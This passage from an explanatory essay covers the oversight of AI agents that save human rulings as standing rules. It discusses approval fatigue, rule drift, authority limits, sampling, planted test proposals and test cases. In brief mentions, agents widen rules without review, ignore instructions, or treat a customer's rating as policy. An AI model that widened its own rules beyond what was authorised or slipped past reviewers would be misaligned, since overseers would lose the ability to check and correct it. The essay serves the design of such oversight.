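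A count of rules can also miss growth within existing rules. *Weber and legal rule evolution* tracked the sections of a law and found that most of its expansion came from revisions to existing sections. A shop could have 200 rules for years while its software keeps expanding what each one covers.

### How fast pizza shops forget

Companies also lose what they have learned, as people leave and skills go unused. Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple measured this in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), using about a year and a half of data from 36 pizza shops in Pennsylvania that belonged to ten franchisees. They treated knowledge as a stock that grows with each pizza a shop makes and shrinks every week. If *q* is the number of pizzas made in week *t* and *λ* is the share of knowledge that survives a week, the stock is:

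*K*<sub>*t*</sub> = *λK*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *q*<sub>*t*</sub>

The *λ* that best explained how each shop's costs changed was about 0.83, which means shops lost roughly 17% of their know-how a week.

| Time since the shop gained the knowledge | Share that remains |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 47% |
| 13 weeks | 9% |
| 1 year | Less than 0.01% |

At that rate, a shop with steady sales never has more than about six weeks' worth of experience (*q*/(1 − 0.83), where *q* is one week's experience), however long it has been open. Knowledge also spread between shops, but only if they had the same owner.

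This is probably near the fast end of the range. Pizza shops lose staff quickly, and the estimate depends on the assumption that knowledge fades at a constant rate. Argote, Sara Beckman and Epple had earlier estimated a loss of about 25% a month at US shipyards in the Second World War. In 2007, Peter Thompson studied the same shipyards with better data and found much slower forgetting.

The pizza shops mostly lost skills, such as how to organise a busy evening. Know-how that they built into a procedure lasted longer. Darr and his colleagues describe a shop that found a way to arrange pepperoni on deep-dish pizzas so that it didn't slide together in the oven. Other shops copied the pattern, and it stayed in use after the people who worked it out had left. A standing rule is much more like the pepperoni pattern than like the skills, and it fades even less, because software retrieves it word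 for word however many staff have left.

### When exceptions become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on an unusually cold morning in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets. After years of archival research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the problem was that managers had mostly followed the safety rules. Many people had assumed that managers knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule.

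The space shuttle's design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They investigated, worked out that a seal could lose a good deal more material and still hold, and officially accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated these steps. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each acceptance made the damage seem more ordinary and gave the engineers a reason to accept it the next time.

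Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, had criticised the same reasoning in 1986. He argued that the seals were not designed to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and surviving a flight with it was no more proof of safety than surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit it. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and the agency had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

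Charles Perrow, who studies industrial accidents, objected in a 1999 afterword to his book *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan attributes too much to culture and too little to power. Engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against the launch the night before, and their managers overruled them after NASA pushed back. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe, so evidently not everyone had come to see the damage as normal.

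Vaughan could reply that even the engineers who objected had accepted earlier damage, and so had a weak case the night before the launch. Another difficulty is that researchers learn about accepted exceptions mainly from disasters. Organisations depart from their own rules all the time, usually without harm, so the Challenger history shows how exceptions can grow but not how often they end badly.

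The Challenger case is still the best-documented human version of a return window that creeps from day 30 to day 60, with each refund used to justify the next. NASA's engineers ran tests and held a formal review at each step. An agent that saves its own refunds as examples would take the same steps within weeks and without any review. It wouldn't have managers pressing it to launch, although a company that judges its agent by resolution rate creates a similar, milder pressure. It also wouldn't have anyone like Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who warned against the launch, unless the company assigns someone to watch how the limit moves.

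### When each reuse counts as a review

Many support departments use a method called Knowledge-Centered Service to keep stored answers accurate. The Consortium for Service Innovation, an association of companies with large support operations, has developed it since 1992. Staff search for an existing article before they work on a customer's problem. If there isn't one, they write one while they solve the case, using the customer's own words and only as much detail as the next person will need.

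The method relies on the principle that "reuse is review". Anyone who uses an article to solve a case has to fix it if it is wrong, or flag it if they aren't sure or don't have permission to edit. The most used articles therefore get the most checks. Editors don't check every article in advance, because many will never be used again. New staff start with limited rights and can publish once a coach is satisfied with their work.

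The principle assumes that readers can spot and correct faults. The support worker has just listened to the customer, knows the product, can test the solution, and has the time and authority to correct the text. If each reader has a 5% chance of spotting a fault, a wrong article lasts for 20 uses on average. An agent that applies the article as an instruction might have a 0.1% chance, in which case the article lasts for 1,000 uses on average. GitHub's Copilot Memory partly avoids this problem by having the agent reread the cited code, but an agent can't check a refund rule that way.

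Companies whose staff and agents use the same articles, such as Sierra's customers, may lose this protection without noticing. Suppose staff used to consult an article 1,000 times a month, and an agent now handles 900 of those cases. The article is used as often as before, but people check it a tenth as often. The 100 cases that still reach staff may be more revealing than average, since the article will have failed to help in many of them, but they won't include customers who believed a wrong answer from the agent.

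### Do agents ignore and forget as people do?

Staff quietly ignore rules they think are wrong, as Joan did with Nichole's advice. This does harm because customers with the same problem get different treatment, some employees ignore rules that exist for good reasons, and the owner of a bad rule may never learn that it is bad. But it also stops many bad rules from doing much damage. Following every rule exactly can disrupt a workplace, and unions sometimes tell members to do so as an alternative to striking.

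Voria and colleagues found that agents also ignore instructions. This resembles human disobedience only if agents are more likely to ignore bad instructions than good ones. The broad refund rule discussed earlier, which gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases, can illustrate the difference if we invent rates at which people and agents follow it.

| Who decides | Follows the rule where it is right | Follows the rule where it is wrong | Right decisions out of 100 |
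|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with good judgement | 90% | 40% | 84 |
| Staff with poor judgement | 90% | 85% | 75 |
| Obedient agent | 95% | 95% | 77 |
| Erratic agent | 60% | 60% | 56 |

The staff with good judgement beat the obedient agent because they break the rule mostly in cases where it is wrong. They lose this advantage if they follow it in more than 75% of those cases. The erratic agent breaks the rule more often than any of them but gains nothing, because its lapses are unrelated to whether the rule is wrong. Real agents probably fall between the last two rows. The coding agents that Xu and Wu tested were closer to the obedient agent, since they usually followed a stale file.

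Forgetting is less selective than disobedience, because Levitt and March report that organisations have trouble retrieving knowledge that is old and unused, which isn't necessarily wrong. Forgetting corrects mistakes only indirectly. When nobody remembers the answer, somebody has to ask again, and the new answer comes from a person who knows how things stand now. With a rule store, nobody has to ask again. Levitt and March anticipated this in 1988, when they called the reliability of computerised retrieval "a mixed blessing" because it does away with the casual checks and lucky experiments of less reliable methods.

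Agents also forget, but they forget different things from people. When a session ends, the shop's agent keeps the rule but loses everything about the kettle that nobody saved, including the customer's story and whatever the supervisor said about the manufacturer. Joan had no rule, but she vaguely remembered an earlier call. That memory was enough to suggest something to try, and because it was vague, she checked with the provider before relying on it.

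Staff who work around a bad rule usually tell nobody, so the rule stays in the manual and the next new employee has to deal with it too. In Xu and Wu's tests, by contrast, Claude Code reported the conflict but usually obeyed the file. A company that collected such reports and assigned someone to read them would learn about its bad rules sooner than most employers do.

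## Which safeguards help, and what do they cost?

A company can guard against a bad standing rule before it saves the ruling, when someone approves the rule, while the agent uses it, and afterwards. Companies rely heavily on approval, but people approve more and check less as requests pile up. Asking a question or two before saving the ruling and checking a small random sample afterwards probably do more good for the money, although the case for both rests mostly on arithmetic.

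### Asking whether the answer is a pattern

The easiest safeguard is to ask the supervisor whether the answer should apply to anyone else. CodeRabbit announces a new learning only after its tool has decided to create it, so a developer who meant a comment as a one-off has to notice the announcement and ask for the learning to be removed.

After the kettle refund, the shop's software could instead ask, "Should the agent do the same next time?" and offer "Only this customer", "Similar cases" and "Keep asking me". If the supervisor doesn't answer, the software should default to "Only this customer", because if that is wrong, the worst result is another question. If the supervisor picks "Similar cases", the software can ask whether those include the faulty toaster on day 60 and the working lamp on day 33. The whole exchange takes perhaps a minute.

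People who know that an answer will bind others may take more care over it, as several of Answer Garden's experts did, or prefer to keep deciding case by case, as most of Yan's participants did. An organization that asks people whether an answer should become a rule should therefore expect fewer rules. Yan also suggests that, before choosing a rule, people see some of the actions it would cover and an estimate of how often the agent would still prompt them.

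### Limiting who can establish what

A supervisor may intend to set a rule without having the authority to do so. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a design called rule-governed memory that checks for this authority before a statement takes effect. A language model proposes what to remember and quotes the words it relied on. Fixed rules then accept the proposal only if the quotation appears word for word in the source and that kind of source is allowed to establish that kind of fact.

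In the paper's example, a student asks an advisory service to write to her in German. She later says that English is fine and mentions that her Bachelor grade was 5.8. The software accepts English as her current preference and keeps German in the history. It rejects the grade because a chat can't establish one. If she asks the service to forget the later message, German becomes her current preference again. The software also deletes every recorded model answer that contains the message, because a deleted error can otherwise return from an old record.

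The shop could write a similar list.

| Source | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | What the customer reports about the item |
| Customer's rating | Nothing about refund policy |
| Supervisor | The refund in one case, up to $100 |
| Head of customer service | Standing rules about refunds |
| Supplier agreement | Whether the manufacturer reimburses the shop |

A happy customer's rating seems to have become a refund policy for the service agent that Shao and colleagues tested. This list would prevent that, but it can't stop a bad rule from the right person. It also requires one model call per message and somebody to keep it up to date. Handschuh and colleagues have run the design once as a demonstration but haven't measured its effect.

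The limits also have to cover every way of changing the store. CodeRabbit lets only administrators edit a learning on its dashboard, but any user can ask the tool in a comment to change or remove one. Handschuh and colleagues warn about another gap, the "decorative check", where the software records a check's result but doesn't act on it. For example, a retailer's software might log each supervisor's $100 limit and still let them refund a $900 oven.

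### How often a rule must apply to be worth making

Someone with full authority still shouldn't turn every answer into a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of two kinds of law. Lawmakers specify a rule, such as a speed limit, in advance. With a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast, courts decide after the event what was allowed. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. Rules suit common situations and standards suit rare ones, because a rule is created once but the cost of applying a standard recurs in every case.

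Escalating every late return works like a standard, since a supervisor decides each case after it happens. Whether a rule would be cheaper depends on three amounts, invented here:

- *F*, the cost of making the rule properly, is $60. This pays for an hour and a half of drafting, checking old cases and getting a second opinion.
- *a*, the cost of asking a supervisor once, is $2, or three minutes.
- *e*, the loss from extra mistakes each time the agent uses the rule, is $0.80. The rule errs two percentage points more often than a supervisor, and each error costs $40.

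The rule pays for itself after *n* uses:

*n* = *F* / (*a* − *e*) = 60 / (2 − 0.80) = 50

| How often the case arises | Time until the rule pays for itself |
|---|---|
| 40 times a week | 9 days |
| Once a week | About a year |
| Once a month | Just over four years |

If 10% of rules go stale each quarter, only about one in six would still be right after those four years, so it isn't worth writing a rule for the monthly case. If the rule's error rate is five percentage points higher than a supervisor's, *e* rises to $2 and the rule never pays for itself, however often the agent uses it.

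Automatic saving hides this trade-off by cutting *F* almost to zero, which makes every rule look worthwhile from its first use. But it skips the work of deciding what the rule should cover, which leads to wrong refunds later. Kaplow identifies another advantage of rules, that people are more likely to follow one they can easily look up. The shop misses this advantage because it doesn't publish its rule. If it did, customers could check it before posting a kettle back.

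A simple way to apply Kaplow's argument is to record each ruling as a single case and propose a rule only when the same question has come up, say, three times in a month. Yan similarly suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, the software could offer a rule for that recipient alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Counting approvals is compatible with this warning if the count only determines when the software proposes a rule, and a person still decides what the rule should be.

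### What approval is worth when requests pile up

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from coding agents. Of the 107 who answered the detailed questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee called reviewing each request "exhausting". These are self-reports, so people probably review requests less carefully than they say. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. Many people therefore seem to save their attention for the riskier requests.

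Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the prompts may deserve approval.

Records of what reviewers did are better evidence. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. The submissions didn't get smaller. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers didn't become more lenient in general.

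The agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was sensible. Yu and colleagues have no measure of the code's quality over time, so they can't rule this out. But they find that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which looks more like habit than careful reassessment. They propose rotating reviewers, having someone else check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own trend next to data on later defects, but they haven't tested any of these remedies.

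Prompts also fail when they leave out what people need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A prompt to approve "Refund faulty items even after the return window closes" has the same fault, because it doesn't show the toaster case behind the rule.

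Rules that send decisions back to people can't make up for lax review. Yan compared people who reviewed every action with people who first wrote standing rules. The rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. When their "ask" rules sent such actions back to them, they approved 67%, while people who decided everything case by case approved 40%. The two groups saw slightly different requests, and the experiment doesn't show why their approval rates differed. The rule-writers felt about as much in control as the others, so supervisors' feelings about an approval step are a poor measure of how well it works.

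A better test is to plant mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends mixing wrong proposals in with real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch, with software that blocks the planted ones before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. The shop could plant "Refund late returns when the customer asks" in its approval queue a few times a year. If the administrator usually approves it, the shop has much less oversight than its procedures suggest. CodeRabbit's approval delay would fail this test whenever nobody reviewed the planted proposal before the deadline.

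### Learning when to avoid a rule

An agent will meet cases that the reviewer didn't think of, even if the reviewer approved the rule carefully. *Remembering Is Not Enough* presents DiscernMem, a system that stores each rule with conditions for when to use it and when to avoid it. The system revises the rule or its conditions based on what happens when agents apply the rule.

DiscernMem works with teams of agents in different roles, such as one that writes answers and one that criticises them, and each rule belongs to one role. After a team finishes a task and gets a score, the software runs the whole task again with only one rule in use, and once more with none:

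Effect of the rule = score with only that rule − score with no rules

If the effect is harmful, a language model checks whether the situation met the rule's conditions.

| What the check finds | What the software does |
|---|---|
| The situation fell outside the rule's conditions | Adds a condition for avoiding the rule, if the model can name one, and leaves the wording alone |
| It fell inside them, and the model can point to a fault in the rule | Repairs the wording |
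| It fell inside them, but the fault isn't clear | Leaves the rule alone and records the harm |

A critic agent had a rule to keep only the director directly credited for a film when several were listed, which had helped with questions about directors. The software then retrieved the rule for a question about who composed the music for *Step Across the Border*, and the critic rejected the correct answer, Fred Frith, because the rule was about directors. DiscernMem attributed the error to the rule's scope and left its wording unchanged, and the rule continued to help with questions about directors.

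Another rule let an agent drop a ball only if it was carrying the ball and the target was "reachable and valid". The agent's observations never indicated whether a target was valid, so it kept picking up and dropping the same ball. This time the rule's wording was at fault, and the software deleted the clause.

Before DiscernMem accepts a repair to a rule, it tests the new wording on the task that went wrong, up to two earlier tasks where the rule had helped, and one related task. On each task, the new wording must do at least as well as both the old rule and no rule, within a small tolerance. DiscernMem widens a rule to new situations only after the rule has helped on at least two different tasks, whereas the kettle rule was extended to every faulty item after a single task.

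The researchers tested DiscernMem with a small language model on trivia, coding and planning tasks, using three frameworks for running teams of agents. It had the highest average score on all three, beating the best alternative by 0.5 to 4.3 points out of 100. Its advantage over having no memory looks far larger, at 11 to 17 points, but the no-memory scores come from another paper. On one framework, DiscernMem scored 80.8 on coding when given no rules, compared with the other paper's no-memory score of 68.4. The full system scored 81.6, so the rules added less than one point.

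The planning tasks on the same framework show what the safeguards contributed.

| Version | Planning score |
|---|---|
| No rules supplied | 26.4 |
| Rules, with neither safeguard | 25.4 |
| Rules with conditions | 26.3 |
| Rules with tested repairs | 27.4 |
| Rules with both | 29.2 |

The rules brought a modest gain with both safeguards and none without them. The test used only 60 planning problems and ran each version once, so chance may explain some of the differences. The versions without conditions also let rules pass between roles, which may have separately hurt the results.

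The method takes a lot of computation. A task that uses three rules needs four extra runs, and testing repairs takes more. The method also needs tasks that software can repeat and score. The shop can simulate a refund decision as often as it likes, but only a supervisor can say whether the decision was right. DiscernMem also never removes a condition for avoiding a rule, so a condition that is too broad stays permanently. That would do little harm in a shop where the agent asks a person whenever it can't use a rule.

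A shop can make the same diagnosis without the replays. If the agent wrongly refunds the toaster on day 60, the kettle rule probably needs a limit, similar to an exception in ripple-down rules. If it sends refunds to the wrong card, the instruction needs fixing. A model that rewrites the rule after every complaint may break wording that was fine.

### Tests with known answers

Xu and colleagues describe how OpenAI checks that its data agent hasn't got worse. Staff choose questions about important figures and write a "golden" database query for each by hand. The software asks the agent each question, runs the query the agent writes, and compares the result with the golden query's result. It accepts differences that don't matter, such as an extra column.

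The shop's version could be a list of cases and correct decisions, such as refunding the kettle on day 33 and refusing the working lamp. Its software would run the list whenever anyone added, merged or reworded a rule. If someone tidying the rules wrote "Be flexible about late returns when the customer has a good reason", a case about a customer who went on holiday and then changed their mind would reveal the problem within minutes. This protects well against drift and takes little effort once the list exists.

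A list of test cases protects less well against stale rules. A golden query runs on current data, so its result changes when the data changes, but a test case has a fixed expected answer. If that answer is a refund for the kettle, an agent that correctly refuses the refund after the manufacturer stops paying will fail the test. The list therefore needs an owner too. A person should also decide the correct answers, because if the model that writes the rules supplies them, the tests mostly measure whether the model is consistent.

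### Sending settled cases back to people

Test cases cover only the problems somebody has thought of. To find the others, the shop can pick some settled returns at random and ask a supervisor what they would have done. If a share *p* of the agent's decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases include at least one wrong decision is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To catch a 5% error rate with 95% probability, the shop needs:

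1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 0.95, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

That means 59 cases.

| True error rate | Cases needed | Supervisor's time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 42 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |

These numbers are for a supervisor who recognises every mistake. A supervisor who recognises only 80% of mistakes needs 74 cases to catch a 5% error rate. The supervisor should also decide each case before seeing what the agent did, or the check will become another approval prompt.

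Reviewing a few cases regularly may be more useful than reviewing an occasional batch. In the earlier example, the shop could expect to pay 1,000 undeserved refunds, worth $40,000, before anybody noticed one. If a supervisor reviews one in ten refunds and recognises 80% of mistakes, the chance of noticing each mistake rises from 0.1% to about 8%. The shop would then expect to pay about 12 undeserved refunds, worth about $500, before somebody noticed one. At 40 refunds a week, the supervisor would do four short reviews, costing $8 a week.

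But reviewing 200 rules as busy as this one would take 40 hours a week. The shop could instead draw one sample from the whole store, which would measure the overall error rate but might miss rules the agent seldom uses. Most shops would do better to sample heavily where mistakes are expensive and hardly at all elsewhere.

### Tracing a rule to its source

When a sampled case turns out wrong, someone has to find the rule that caused it and the human ruling that the rule came from. In *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a Cursor customer complains that GitHub comments show a learned rule's title and a link, but not necessarily its full text, scope or status. The customer wants an agent to compare each proposed rule with the team's existing ones and a person to approve it in a pull request. Bugbot's own copy would then be switched off, leaving one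 official version. CodeRabbit can already do part of this by opening a pull request that adds selected learnings to a file, each with the repository and pull request it came from.

A record of where each policy came from takes little storage, but it may contain customers' personal details, and it helps only if people can act on it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted. Most of the commercial agents they examined did better.

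### The case against heavy safeguards

Every safeguard that requires a person's input uses up attention, so adding more can make all of them worse. Suppose the shop's software proposes 50 rules a week, six of them wrong. An administrator who rushes through all 50 catches 20% of the bad ones, or about one. Now suppose the administrator sees only the ten proposals that involve money or deletions, four of them wrong. By reading these carefully, the administrator catches 80% of the bad ones, or about three. The rates are invented, but the habits that Salerno and Yu describe make the pattern plausible.

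Refusing to make rules also has drawbacks. Suppose a certain kind of return is a close call, and each supervisor approves 80% of them more or less at random. Two customers with identical kettles will then get different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Each answer may be defensible, but the customer who was refused has a fair complaint, which a standing rule would have prevented. Customers also wait while the agent asks a supervisor. In Yu's data, the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of longer queues.

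These are good reasons to use safeguards sparingly. The rule about writing "USD" next to amounts needs no approval, since anyone who dislikes the result can see it and change it. Heavier safeguards suit rules like the refund rule, where the agent acts often, each mistake costs real money, and the people who benefit from a mistake won't report it.

### The kettle again

When the supervisor says yes on day 33, the agent pays at once, so the customer doesn't wait for the shop to make policy. The software records the ruling as applying to that one case. At the month's third late return of a faulty item, the software shows a prompt asking whether the agent should handle similar cases alone.

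The supervisor says yes, refuses the toaster and the lamp, and sets the limit at day 45. When asked why, the supervisor says the manufacturer reimburses the shop, and the software makes reimbursement a condition. The supervisor can't set refund policy, so the proposal goes to the head of customer service with a list of last year's returns whose outcomes it would have changed.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
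| Rule | Refund a faulty item returned on days 31 to 45 if it cost $100 or less and its manufacturer reimburses the shop |
| Ask a person when | The item cost more than $100, the customer has had two refunds this year, or the reimbursement is in doubt |
| Don't use for | Working items; returns after day 45 |
| Original ruling | "Actually, refund this one, it's faulty": kettle, $40, day 33, with a link to the conversation |
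| Reason | The manufacturer reimburses the shop for faulty goods |
| Proposed by | Returns supervisor, who can approve single refunds up to $100 |
| Approved by | Head of customer service, 12 January, after reading the list of changed cases |
| Test cases | Kettle, day 33: refund. Lamp, day 33: refuse. Toaster, day 60: refuse. Iron, day 40, no reimbursement: ask |
| Depends on | The supplier agreement; any change to it suspends the rule |
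| Next review | 9 March, then every eight weeks |
| Expiry | 12 July, after which the agent asks again |
| Sampling | One use in ten goes to a supervisor who can't see the agent's decision |

When the manufacturer ends its scheme in March, the shop updates the agreement, the software suspends the rule, and the agent asks about the next faulty kettle. This works only if the purchasing department records the change. Otherwise, the reviewer may catch the problem on 9 March, but only by checking the agreement as well as the rule.

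Making the rule costs about $60, and reviews and sampling add $10.50 a week. If 40 returns a week meet its conditions, asking about each one would cost $80 a week. If only one a month does, the shop should apply the kettle ruling to that return alone and let the agent ask about the next one.
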